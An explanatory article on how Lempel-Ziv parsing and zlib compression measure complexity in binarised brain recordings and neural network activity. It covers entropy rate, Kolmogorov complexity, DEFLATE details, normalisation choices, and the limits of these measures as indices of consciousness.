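# Lempel-Ziv and zlib compression as measures of complexity in brain and network activity, and their limits as measures of consciousness

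## What compression measures and why it was applied to brain activity

Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how hard a sequence of symbols is to compress. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced it in 1976 for binary sequences, and their later work on the same idea became the basis of zip compression. Neuroscientists have applied it to brain recordings for more than twenty years. They turn a recording into a string of zeros and ones, compress the string, and use the compressed size to estimate how much non-repetitive activity the recording contains. This size tends to fall in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so many researchers also use it as an index of consciousness. The string can be compressed with a general-purpose file compressor, such as the software library zlib. The same method works on artificial neural networks, whose units also produce a table of activity over time.

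Most of the brain recordings come from electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG). EEG measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. MEG detects the magnetic fields that currents in neurons generate, and it locates their origin more precisely than EEG does. Some experiments add transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse briefly disturbs the cortex, the brain's outer layer, while EEG electrodes record the response. *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* (Scott and Carhart-Harris, 2019) repeats a common comparison of this method to hitting a bell and measuring how complex the reverberations are.

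### From a recording to a compressed size

The starting point is an activity matrix, with one row for each channel (an electrode, a neuron or a network unit) and one column for each time step. Suppose that four electrodes record eight time steps, and that the signal strengths at electrode 1 are 9, 3, 8, 2, 9, 4, 7 and 2. Their mean is 5.5. Binarisation replaces every value above this threshold by 1 and every value below it by 0, so electrode 1 becomes 10101010. The other three electrodes, each with its own mean as threshold, might complete the matrix like this:

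| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Electrode 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Electrode 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Electrode 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Flattening turns the matrix into a single string. Reading down each column in turn gives 1100 0011 1100 0011 1100 0011 1100 0101, with spaces added only for readability.

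A toy compressor can shorten this string by listing each distinct column once and then referring to the columns by short labels. Column 1100 occurs four times, 0011 three times and 0101 once, so the list of three distinct columns takes 12 bits. If the labels are 0, 10 and 11, with the shortest for the most common column, the sequence of eight labels takes another 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 bits. The compressed size is 24 bits and the raw size is 32, so the compressed fraction is 0.75. The 8 bits saved are redundancy, the part of a string's length that a compressor can remove without loss. The list and the labels are enough to rebuild all 32 symbols exactly. If all eight columns had differed, the list alone would have taken 32 bits and the compressor would have saved nothing.

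Real compressors look for repeats of any length at any position, and real matrices are much larger. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, used ten-second segments of 25-channel EEG sampled 250 times per second, so each flattened string had 62,500 symbols. They binarised the signal's amplitude (the momentary size of the oscillation regardless of sign) rather than its raw voltage, with each channel's mean amplitude as the threshold. A Lempel-Ziv algorithm then built a list of distinct binary "words" from the string, and the complexity is proportional to the length of that list. Schartner and colleagues liken it to the size of a compressed computer file. They tried several Lempel-Ziv implementations and got nearly identical results. A later anaesthesia study, *Recovery of consciousness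 and cognition after general anesthesia in humans*, adopted the procedure with four-second windows. Recordings of single neurons can skip binarisation because, as Cofré and Destexhe (2025) note in *Entropy and Complexity Tools Across Scales in Neuroscience*, a 1 for each firing and a 0 for each silence already makes a binary sequence.

### Entropy and entropy rate

Information theory explains what sets the compressed size. Claude Shannon, who founded the field in 1948, defined the entropy of a random source whose outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on as

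H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ).

Entropy (H) measures the average uncertainty about the next outcome, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, emphasise a more practical interpretation, in which entropy is the number of bits it takes to encode an outcome. By Shannon's coding theorem, H ≤ L ≤ H + 1, where L is the average label length of the best possible code. The columns of the toy matrix occur with frequencies 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1.41 bits per column. The labels above averaged 1.5 bits, which is within the theorem's bounds.

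The entropy depends on what counts as an outcome. If each single symbol is an outcome, the flattened string has 16 ones among 32 symbols, and its entropy is 1 bit per symbol, the highest possible value. This quantity, the source entropy, depends only on the proportion of ones and not on their order, so it does not reflect any of the repetition that the toy compressor used. *Organized Complexity* (2016) makes the more general point that Shannon's formula, applied to character frequencies, does not give the true minimum length of a compressed text.

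The entropy rate depends on the order of the symbols. It is the average number of bits of new information per symbol, given everything the source has produced before. *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function* (Montoya, Cifre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a two-state chain, which at each step either repeats its last symbol or switches to the other. Zeros and ones are equally common in the long run, so the source entropy is 1 bit. But if the chain switches only one time in ten, the next symbol is easy to guess, and the entropy rate is 0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits. The most persistent chain in the paper's simulations switched one time in forty, for a rate of 0.17 bits.

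For a stationary source, one whose statistics stay the same over time, no lossless compressor can average fewer bits per symbol than the entropy rate. This follows from applying the coding theorem to a block of n symbols treated as one outcome. The best code needs an average of at least the block's entropy and at most one bit more. That adds at most 1/n bits per symbol, which approaches zero as the block grows. In the chain that switches one time in ten, the first symbol carries 1 bit and every later one carries 0.469. The entropy per symbol is 0.52 bits for a block of ten and 0.474 for a block of a hundred. As blocks get longer, it approaches the entropy rate of 0.469 but never falls below it.

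Shannon's argument assumes that whoever designs the code knows the probabilities. Nobody knows them for a brain, but a Lempel-Ziv compressor works without them because it builds its list of words from the string itself. Ziv proved that the method still reaches the limit. As Montoya and colleagues report his theorem, the normalised complexity from the 1976 algorithm (LZ76) converges on the entropy rate as the string grows, provided the source is stationary and ergodic, which means one long recording is representative of everything the source does. The convergence is slow, and in their simulated chains the complexity rose and fell with the entropy rate but stayed above it at the lengths they tried.

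### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy describes a source, so a single string has no entropy until someone assigns probabilities to it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed a measure that applies to individual strings. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then halts. The string 0101…, repeated for a million symbols, has a very low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can have a program that is more than ten bits shorter than the string.

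The length of a program depends on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that switching from one universal language to another changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, which is the same for every string.

Tagliazucchi (2017) notes in *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology* that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for arbitrary strings, and then turns to Lempel-Ziv compression as an approximation. If an algorithm could compute Kolmogorov complexity, a small program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. That program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

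Compression can still set a ceiling. A compressed file together with the program that unpacks it is itself a program that outputs the original string. The shortest such program cannot be longer than this one, so

Kolmogorov complexity ≤ compressed size + size of the decompressor.

The decompressor is the same size for every string, so it far outweighs the rest of the total for the 32-symbol toy string but matters much less for a recording of many thousands of symbols. The upper bound may also be far above the true value. For example, a short program can print the first million binary digits of π, but a Lempel-Ziv compressor barely shrinks them because they contain almost no repetition it can use.

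### Two readings of a compressed size

Compressed size estimates the entropy of a source, a statistical measure of how unpredictable it is from one symbol to the next. It also bounds the Kolmogorov complexity of the recorded string, which is the length of its shortest description. Grünwald and Vitányi show that these two quantities can differ greatly. A source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, but each message may be a string of enormous Kolmogorov complexity. They also quote Kolmogorov's contrast between a stream of congratulatory telegrams and a novel. Probabilities suit the telegrams, but it is unclear what probability distribution to use for the novel.

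On average, though, Kolmogorov complexity and entropy are close for simple sources. A theorem in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) covers any source whose probabilities a program can compute. The expected Kolmogorov complexity of the source's output is at least the entropy, and exceeds it by at most the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities, give or take a constant. The two-message source is consistent with the theorem, because a program that computes its probabilities has to contain both messages, which allows a gap as large as the messages.

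For brain recordings, the statistical reading is safer. *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity*, a guide for practitioners, calls the algorithmic reading "brittle in theory and of limited use in practice". Its objection is that the constant separating description lengths in different programming languages has no upper limit across languages, so the choice of language can decide which of two finite strings counts as more complex. The compressed sizes of two recordings can still be compared if the recordings are equally long and go through the same compressor, but the objection weakens the inference that the recording with the smaller file also has the shorter minimal description.

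The statistical reading requires a stationary source, one whose statistics stay constant over time, because entropy rate is defined for such sources. Cofré and Destexhe observe that neural data are often not stationary, which makes it hard to tell real variability from an artefact of drifting statistics. Constant statistics are more plausible within short windows, but these also give the compressor fewer symbols, which leaves the estimate further from its limit.

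### From information theory to consciousness research

Research on consciousness separates its level from its content. The level is whether a person is conscious and to what degree, such as awake, lightly sedated or deeply anaesthetised. The content is what the person experiences, such as a red patch or a toothache. A compressor returns one number per recording, which may rank levels but cannot identify what the person is experiencing.

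Experimenters have to establish the level by other means, usually from behaviour. Schartner and colleagues used the Ramsay sedation scale, on which a slowed response to commands scored 3 and no response scored 5. An unresponsive person may still be having experiences, so Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, also accept delayed reports, such as those from people who describe a dream after waking from ketamine anaesthesia. Authors also use different terms. Scott and Carhart-Harris contrast content with arousal, or wakefulness, and argue that Lempel-Ziv complexity follows content. By content they mean the richness of experience as a whole, which is closer to a level than to any particular thing experienced.

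Compression was first applied to EEG as a practical tool. *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity* cites early applications to epileptic seizures in 1998 and to the depth of anaesthesia in 2001. The theoretical motive came from *A measure for brain complexity* (1994), in which the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman addressed an apparent tension between the specialisation of local brain areas and the way the brain works as a whole during perception and behaviour. They proposed a quantity, neural complexity, that is high when specialised and coordinated activity coexist and low when the parts of a system are either completely independent or completely dependent on one another.

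Tononi and Edelman applied the idea to consciousness in 1998. According to Sarasso and colleagues, they began with the introspective observation that each experience is unified and differs from a vast number of other possible experiences. They inferred that the neural process behind experience must combine integration, in which the parts constrain one another, with differentiation, a large repertoire of distinct states.

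Neural complexity was hard to use on real data because it averages the information shared between two parts of a system over many possible divisions, and 25 channels alone can be divided into two groups in more than 16 million ways. A Lempel-Ziv compressor needs only the activity matrix flattened into a string. If a brain passes through many different states, the matrix fills with different columns and the compressor's list of words grows. Compression therefore offered an estimate of differentiation that took less computation. In 2013 Casali and colleagues applied it to the EEG response to a TMS pulse, and two years later Schartner and colleagues applied it to many channels of spontaneous activity. The psychologist Robin Carhart-Harris's entropic brain hypothesis gave another reason to use it. *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up* (2020) summarises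 the hypothesis as saying that richer experience may require more diverse brain configurations, which should raise the entropy rate of the recorded signals.

Tononi and Edelman asked for both differentiation and integration. Schartner and colleagues state that on spontaneous recordings, Lempel-Ziv complexity strictly reflects only differentiation. Sarasso and colleagues explain that a varied time series may come from one system of interacting elements or from a collection of independent ones. For example, four electrodes, one on each of four people's heads, would also produce a matrix that is hard to compress.

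## How Lempel-Ziv parsing and zlib work

Lempel-Ziv methods read a string from left to right, cut it into words, and describe each word by pointing to an earlier part of the same string. Lempel and Ziv published versions in 1976, 1977 and 1978, which differ in what earlier parts of the string a word can point to. The number of words in an LZ76 or LZ78 parsing can be used directly as a complexity score. LZ77 became part of zlib, where the measure is the size of the compressed output in bytes.

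### LZ76

In LZ76, each word is the shortest string from the current position onwards that has not occurred earlier. Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Typical Strings*, describe the same step as finding the longest match with the text so far and extending it by one symbol. The match may overlap the word itself, as long as it starts earlier. The 16-symbol string 0001101001000101 gives six words:

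| Word number | Longest match | Where the match occurred | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | 0 |
| 2 | 00 | positions 1–2 | 001 |
| 3 | 1 | position 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | positions 5–6 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | positions 7–9 | 1000 |
| 6 | 101 | positions 5–7 | 101 |

The word 001 begins at position 2, and its match begins at position 1, so the two overlap by one symbol. The final word, 101, is not new, because the string ends before a mismatch occurs. The formal definition in *On the Distribution Function of the Complexity of Finite Sequences* allows this only for the last word. It gives every sequence exactly one parse, so all correct LZ76 programs return the same count for a given sequence.

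A string of sixteen zeros gives two words, 0 and a word that copies the preceding symbol fifteen times. The alternating string 0101010101010101 gives three words: 0, 1 and a copy that covers the remaining fourteen symbols. LZ76 therefore ranks these three strings sensibly even at this length.

Erturk and colleagues convert the word count m into an approximate description length by multiplying it by log₂ n, where n is the length of the string, because pointing to one of n positions takes about log₂ n bits. For 16 symbols that is 4 bits per word, so the string of zeros scores 8 bits and the irregular string scores 24, more than the 16 bits needed to write it out in full. The formula is accurate only for long strings. For short ones it moves in coarse steps, and here each extra word adds 4 bits, a quarter of the raw length.

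### LZ78

In *Compression of Individual Sequences via Variable-Rate Coding*, Ziv and Lempel (1978) used a narrower rule. Each new word, usually called a phrase in this version, is an earlier phrase plus one symbol. A match does not count if it begins in the middle of an earlier phrase or crosses the boundary between two phrases. The 16-symbol example gives seven phrases under this rule: 0, 00, 1, 10, 100, 1000, 101. The methods first differ at the second phrase, where LZ76 can copy 00 and extend it to 001, but LZ78 has only the phrase 0 to build on and stops at 00.

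*Pushdown and Lempel-Ziv Depth* (2020) describes how LZ78 encodes each phrase as a pointer to the earlier phrase it extends, followed by one new bit. The first phrase can only extend the empty string, so it needs no pointer. The second can extend either the empty string or the first phrase, so its pointer takes 1 bit. The third and fourth pointers take 2 bits each, and the fifth to seventh take 3 bits each. The seven phrases therefore take 21 bits in total, 14 for the pointers and 7 for the new bits.

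LZ78 splits sixteen zeros into 0, 00, 000, 0000, 00000 and a leftover 0. These six phrases take 17 bits, so LZ78 does not compress even a constant string at this length. It splits the alternating string into seven phrases (0, 1, 01, 010, 10, 101 and 0101), the same number as for the irregular string.

Every binary string of 16 symbols gives six, seven or eight phrases, so we can't learn much from the count about how orderly such a string is. The first five phrases can be at most 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 symbols long, which adds up to 15, so at least one more is needed. There can't be more than eight, because the eight shortest distinct phrases (two of one symbol, four of two and two of three) already use all 16 symbols.

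LZ76 and LZ78 still give very different counts on long, regular strings. A constant string of 62,500 symbols, the length of Schartner and colleagues' EEG strings, has two LZ76 words but 354 LZ78 phrases, because each LZ78 phrase can be only one symbol longer than the previous one. According to a bound in *Pushdown and Lempel-Ziv Depth*, the LZ78 output for any repeated pattern grows at most roughly as the square root of the string's length, multiplied by a logarithm. The output therefore becomes a negligible fraction of the string, but only when the string is long.

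LZ78 is also more sensitive than LZ76 to small changes in regular strings. Erturk and colleagues flipped single bits in strings of 200 symbols and measured the change in complexity on a scale from 0 to 200. For uniformly random strings, the average change was 3.0 for LZ78 and 2.5 for LZ76. But nearly all random strings are highly complex, so the researchers also drew a sample that gave every level of complexity equal weight. In this sample, the average change was 35 for LZ78 and 6.6 for LZ76. The difference is probably because one altered bit moves the later phrase boundaries, and LZ78 can reuse only whole phrases. If the same holds for longer strings, a few noisy samples in a slow, regular recording would change an LZ78 score more than an LZ76 score.

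### Convergence on the entropy rate

A rough calculation shows why both counts approach the entropy rate on long strings. If a source has an entropy rate of h bits per symbol, a typical stretch of L symbols has a probability of about 2^(−hL). A string of n symbols probably contains an earlier copy of that stretch if n × 2^(−hL) is at least about 1, which holds for L up to log₂(n)/h. Words therefore grow to about log₂(n)/h symbols, and the string breaks into about nh/log₂ n of them. Each pointer takes about log₂ n bits, so the total is about nh bits, or h bits per symbol.

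For 62,500 tosses of a fair coin, this predicts about 3,900 words of about 16 symbols each. For a sequence of the same length from the two-state chain that switches one time in ten, with an entropy of 0.469 bits per symbol, it predicts about 1,840 words of about 34 symbols each.

The theorems make this exact in the limit. For a stationary and ergodic source,

m log₂ n / n → h for LZ76, and c log₂ c / n → h for LZ78,

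where c is the number of LZ78 phrases. *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory* (2024) notes that LZ78 converges almost surely. This means that the result holds with probability 1 for the single string that the source produces, and not only for the average over many strings. The expression c log₂ c also stands in for a real file size. According to *Lempel-Ziv Complexity, Empirical Entropies, and Chain Rules* (2025), the length of the LZ78 output is at most c log₂ c plus an amount that, per symbol, vanishes as the string grows.

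Neither theorem gives an accuracy at any particular length. A constant string has an entropy rate of zero, so any positive estimate for it is pure error:

| Length of constant string | LZ76 estimate (bits per symbol) | LZ78 estimate (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 62,500 | 0.0005 | 0.048 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00004 | 0.015 |

Errors are large for complex strings too. The string with the most LZ78 phrases for its length lists all binary words in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. If the list stops after the words of 12 symbols, the string has 90,114 symbols and 8,190 phrases, which gives an estimate of 1.18 bits per symbol, although no binary string needs more than 1. The estimate is still 1.11 when the list continues to words of 20 symbols and the string is almost 40 million symbols long. LZ76 estimates can also exceed this limit,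 and Erturk and colleagues searched up to 1.3 bits per symbol to make sure they included the most complex strings.

Convergence is slow because word length grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Doubling a recording adds only 1/h symbols to a typical word, which is one symbol for a fair coin and about two for the chain above. In recordings of realistic size, the parsing can therefore fail to use structure that spans hundreds of symbols. *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity* recommends LZ76 partly because its authors have found that it converges faster than LZ77 and LZ78. The constant strings are consistent with that advice, although they are an extreme case.

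The 1978 theory also covers individual strings and needs no assumption about a source, which is attractive for brain recordings that may not be stationary. It compares LZ78 with encoders that have a limited number of internal states, none of which can compress a long string to much less than c log₂ c bits. *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory* notes that this limit applies when the number of states is negligible next to the length of the string, and that LZ78 itself needs more states than that.

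### LZ77 and DEFLATE

In 1977, Ziv and Lempel presented LZ77 as an adaptation of the copying procedure from their 1976 study of complexity. An LZ77 compressor keeps a window of the most recent symbols and searches it for the longest match to the symbols that come next. A match can begin at any earlier symbol, as in LZ76, but only if that symbol is still in the window.

zlib uses DEFLATE, a format that Phil Katz designed and that Deutsch (1996), in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*, documented. DEFLATE works on bytes, which are groups of eight bits with values from 0 to 255. At each position, the compressor takes the next three bytes and consults a table of places where the same three occurred before. If there are none, it writes the current byte unchanged, as a "literal", and moves on by one byte. Otherwise it compares the earlier places, picks the one with the longest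 match, and writes a back-reference made up of a length and a distance. The length can be from 3 to 258 bytes and the distance from 1 to 32,768 bytes.

As in LZ76, a copy may overlap the bytes it is copied from. If the last two bytes are X and Y, a back-reference with length 5 and distance 2 produces XYXYX. A constant recording therefore becomes one literal followed by a series of back-references, each covering up to 258 bytes. Every back-reference takes at least 2 bits, one for the length and one for the distance, so DEFLATE cannot shrink data by more than a factor of about 1,030, however simple the pattern.

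Huffman coding then shortens the list of literals and back-references by giving common items short codes and rare items long ones. The labels 0, 10 and 11 for the columns of the toy matrix were a Huffman code. DEFLATE uses one set of codes for literals and lengths and another for distances. It divides the data into blocks, and the compressor can choose one of three formats for each:

- A dynamic block carries its own code tables, which fit the data but take up space.
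- A fixed block uses standard tables from the specification and suits short inputs.
- A stored block holds the raw bytes, for data that would otherwise grow.

Stored blocks limit how much data can grow when it doesn't compress. Deutsch gives a maximum expansion of 5 bytes per 32-kilobyte block, or 0.015 per cent for large data sets. English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

The specification fixes the format but leaves the search for matches partly to the software. A compressor may stop checking candidate matches after a set number. It may also delay accepting a match in case a longer one begins at the next byte. Faster settings skip some of this work and produce larger files. Unlike an LZ76 count, a zlib size depends on the program's settings, so a study that reports a zlib size should also report the compression level.

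zlib wraps the DEFLATE data in a 2-byte header and a 4-byte checksum, as Deutsch and Gailly (1996), in *ZLIB Compressed Data Format Specification version 3.3*, lay out. These six bytes matter for short strings. Packed eight symbols to a byte, the 16-symbol example becomes two bytes with the values 26 and 69. A fixed block needs 3 bits to announce its type, 8 bits for each of the two literals and 7 bits to mark its end. The total of 26 bits fills four bytes, and the wrapper raises it to ten. The "compressed" string is five times as long as the original.

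Sixteen zeros packed the same way also produce ten bytes of zlib output. Two identical bytes are too few for a back-reference, and the standard table gives every byte value below 144 an 8-bit code, so at this length zlib returns the same size for a constant string and an irregular one.

### Bytes, floats and the window

Storing each binary symbol in its own byte makes the difference visible again. Sixteen zero bytes need one literal and one back-reference of length 15, and fit in about ten bytes with the wrapper. The irregular example now needs nine literals and two back-references, and takes 20 bytes. A back-reference must cover at least three bytes, so a repeat of three symbols is long enough only when each symbol has its own byte.

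For long recordings, the choice of encoding also changes the compressed fraction. A string of fair coin tosses packed eight to a byte has no redundancy for zlib to remove, so its compressed fraction is about 1. With one byte per toss, the string uses only two of the 256 possible byte values, so seven of every eight bits are redundant. An ideal compressor would then reach a compressed fraction of one-eighth, even though the tosses contain no pattern. Researchers who compare compressed fractions have to use the same encoding throughout.

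Packing can also hide repeats in recordings with several channels. With 25 channels, each column of the matrix takes 25 bits, or three bytes and one bit. The next column therefore starts one bit further into a byte, so the same pattern of activity produces different byte values. Two identical columns become identical bytes only when they are a multiple of eight time steps apart. Matrices with 24 or 32 channels avoid this problem because each column fills a whole number of bytes.

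Raw measurements are usually stored as 4-byte floating-point numbers, which zlib can barely compress. The format puts a number's sign and rough size in the first bytes and its fine detail in the last ones. For example, 0.7 is stored as the bytes 63, 51, 51 and 51, and 0.7001 as 63, 51, 57 and 193. The numbers differ by about one part in seven thousand, but only their first two bytes match, and a back-reference must cover at least three. In real recordings, noise makes the last bytes close to random.

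Huffman coding can still save space on the first byte, which takes few different values. If the other three bytes are effectively random, the compressed fraction cannot fall below 0.75, even for a slow, easily predictable oscillation. Exact repetitions are an exception. Many artificial networks contain units that output exactly zero when inactive, and long runs of zeros compress very well. The compressed size of such a network's raw floats may therefore mostly reflect how many units are silent.

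The window also limits how far back in time zlib can find repeats. If a researcher records a network of 1,024 units as 4-byte floats, one time step after another, each step fills 4,096 bytes and the 32,768-byte window covers exactly eight steps. If the network returned to the same state every eight steps, the repeat would lie at the edge of the window, and a compressor with a shorter window, which Deutsch's specification permits, would miss it. If the network cycled through ten states, always in the same order and with exactly the same values, zlib could not match any state to its previous occurrence, so the compressed size of this perfectly periodic recording could be close to that of noise.

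Reducing the data to binary symbols extends the reach. The number of time steps in the window depends on the encoding:

| Encoding of 1,024 units | Bytes per time step | Time steps within the window |
|---|---|---|
| 4-byte float | 4,096 | 8 |
| One byte per binary symbol | 1,024 | 32 |
| Eight binary symbols per byte | 128 | 256 |

If the matrix is flattened one unit at a time instead, the window holds 8,192 consecutive float values from a single unit, which is enough to find slow rhythms. But in a recording longer than that, the same moments in two units are always too far apart for zlib to detect that the units behave alike. The window would also limit matching in the EEG strings of 62,500 symbols. At one byte per symbol, and with the columns in order, it would span about 1,310 of the 2,500 time steps, or a little over five of the ten seconds. LZ76 and LZ78 have no window and can use patterns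 from as far back as the start of the string.

One compromise between raw floats and binary symbols is to sort the values into a moderate number of bins. Fuhrer, Blenkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-based Encoded Information Quantification in Neurophysiological Recordings*, divided the range of their signals into 2 to 128 equal steps and passed the bin numbers to gzip, which also uses DEFLATE. Their purpose was to measure how similar two brain responses are. They used the normalised compression distance,

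NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the compressed size and xy is one signal followed by the other. If x and y share their patterns, the compressor can describe the second signal by pointing to the first, and the distance is close to 0. If they share nothing, it is close to 1. On simulated responses, the method detected 66 per cent of the differences with 32 or more bins and 45 per cent with fewer. Cruder symbols had discarded some of the differences between the signals.

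The window limit also affects the distance. If a patternless signal of 40,000 bytes is compared with itself, the distance should be 0. But each byte of the second copy lies 40,000 bytes after its original, beyond the window, so zlib can't use the first copy to shorten the second. The combined file compresses to about twice the size of one compressed copy, which gives a distance of about 1, the value for unrelated signals. Fuhrer and colleagues compared responses of only 401 or 501 samples, so this error should not affect their results. They suggest that newer compressors such as LZMA or Brotli might suit longer sequences, but they did not test this.

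### How much the choice of compressor matters

*Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity* (Garrone, 2025) applies several compression methods to data from a simulation of elderly people and their caregivers. Each pair produced a sequence of symbols for each of several variables. Garrone compressed the same sequences with gzip, bzip2 and LZMA and also computed a normalised LZ78 complexity. LZMA combines the search for earlier copies with a statistical model of which symbols follow which. bzip2 rearranges each block of data so that symbols from similar contexts end up side by side. It does not look for earlier copies, so it is not a Lempel-Ziv method, although Garrone classifies all three programs as such.

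The sizes from the three programs were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.99 for gzip with LZMA and 0.98 for bzip2 with either. LZ78 had lower correlations of 0.82 with gzip, 0.85 with LZMA and 0.90 with bzip2. Garrone's text gives these as roughly 0.7 to 0.8, which does not match his correlation matrix. Garrone interprets the lower correlations as evidence that LZ78 measures the arrival of new patterns, while the file compressors measure redundancy. They could also arise because the LZ78 score was normalised differently. The high correlations between the three programs may overstate how closely they agree. If the correlations pool all the variables, they partly reflect differences that any compressor would detect, such as the difference between a yes/no variable and one with many possible values.

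The average sizes, in bits per symbol, were less alike:

| Variable | Estimated entropy rate | gzip | bzip2 | LZMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiving effort | 1.15 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 2.13 |
| Hours of care not provided | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.67 | 3.52 |
| Caregiver overwhelmed (yes/no) | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Walkability of the area | 2.34 | 2.03 | 1.79 | 2.55 |

Garrone describes LZMA as generally the strongest of the three compressors, but it produced the largest files for every variable, probably because overhead takes up a larger share of the file when sequences are short. For walkability, gzip and bzip2 both went below the estimated entropy rate. No lossless compressor can average less than the true rate, so the estimate was probably too high. Most of the models used for the estimate treated each symbol as independent of the ones before, which ignores any saving from their order.

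Erturk and colleagues compared measures on strings of 200 symbols, again weighting every level of complexity equally. LZ76 agreed more closely with context tree weighting than with LZ78. Context tree weighting predicts each bit from the bits just before it and adds up its prediction errors. The result surprised the researchers because both Lempel-Ziv methods match substrings and context tree weighting does not. Implementations may have agreed more closely in Schartner and colleagues' EEG data because those strings were more than 300 times longer and covered a much narrower range of complexity than this sample, which ran from constant strings to random ones.

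Two compressors can rank data similarly but produce different sizes, so their values are not interchangeable. In Garrone's data, gzip and LZMA sizes had a correlation of 0.99, but the average LZMA size was 1.3 to 2.6 times the gzip size, depending on the variable.

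## From compressed size to a complexity score

A longer recording has a larger compressed size even if its activity is no more varied, so researchers rarely compare the sizes directly. They turn each size into a score by comparing it with a reference, such as the length of the string or the compressed size of a shuffled copy. The choice of reference can change which of two recordings scores higher.

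### Ratio, fraction and saving

A 10,000-byte recording that compresses to 2,500 bytes has a compression ratio of 4, a compressed fraction of 0.25 and a saving (the share of bytes removed) of 0.75. If the activity were more irregular and the file shrank only to 5,000 bytes, the ratio would fall to 2 and the saving to 0.5, but the fraction would rise to 0.5. A complexity score should go up when data are harder to compress, so it has to use the compressed fraction, which researchers can get by inverting the compression ratio.

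Authors define "compression ratio" differently. *Lempel-Ziv Complexity Reference* (Ruffini, 2017), a technical note on normalising these measures, defines it as compressed length divided by original length. So does *Universal and efficient entropy estimation using a compression algorithm* (Avinery, Kornreich and Beck, 2017), which estimates the entropy of simulated magnets and proteins. A high ratio in these papers means the data are complex, whereas under the more common definition, original length divided by compressed length, it means they are redundant.

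Compression ratios also have to be inverted before they are averaged. Suppose two 10,000-byte recordings have ratios of 2 and 8, so they compress to 5,000 and 1,250 bytes. Inverting each ratio gives compressed fractions of 0.5 and 0.125, which average 0.3125. This equals the total compressed size divided by the total raw size, 6,250/20,000. Averaging the ratios first gives 5, whose inverse is only 0.2, because the more compressible recording has the larger ratio and so counts for more in the average.

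This can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose two other recordings of the same length both have a ratio of 4. They are easier to compress than the first pair, since together they take up 5,000 bytes instead of 6,250, and their average fraction is 0.25 instead of 0.3125. But their average ratio is 4 instead of 5, which wrongly suggests that they are harder to compress.

### Dividing by length

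Dividing the compressed size in bits by the number of symbols n gives a score in bits per symbol. Ruffini calls this the "purest" normalisation and names it ρ₀. He calculates the compressed size with LZW, a variant of LZ78 that starts with a dictionary of the single symbols. For LZ76, which produces a word count m, the usual formula is

score = m / (n/log₂ n) = m log₂ n / n.

This is also in bits per symbol, and it converges on the entropy rate as the string grows. *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity* interprets half the entropy rate as approximately the chance of guessing the next symbol wrongly with the best strategy. That is exact for a fair coin, but in general half the entropy rate is an upper limit on the error. For example, if 10 per cent of symbols are ones and their order is random, the entropy rate is 0.47 and half of it is 0.23, but always guessing 0 is wrong only 10 per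 cent of the time.

The formula removes most of the effect of signal length. *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* gives this as the reason for using it, since the raw count depends strongly on length. Cofré and Destexhe instead define normalised complexity as m/n, the number of words per symbol. Without the logarithm, this measure doesn't settle at a fixed value as the signal gets longer. For a fair coin, m/n is about 1/log₂ n, so the score halves from 0.10 for 1,024 symbols to 0.05 for about a million, even though the coin is the same.

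Three strings of 1,024 symbols can serve as test cases for the normalisations. At this length log₂ n is 10, so n/log₂ n is 102.4.

- An alternating string, 0101…, has 3 words and scores 0.03.
- A string of fair coin tosses has about 102 words and scores about 1.
- A random string with 10 per cent ones has about 48 words and scores about 0.47.

The counts for the two random strings come from the asymptotic formula m ≈ nh/log₂ n, where h is the entropy rate. Real counts at this length are somewhat higher.

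The third string has no pattern in the order of its symbols, but it scores less than half as much as the coin tosses, only because zeros are so common. *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv complexity* points out that using n/log n implicitly assumes a Shannon entropy of 1, which for binary data means equal numbers of zeros and ones. If one recording has fewer ones than another, its score can be lower even when neither contains repetition beyond chance.

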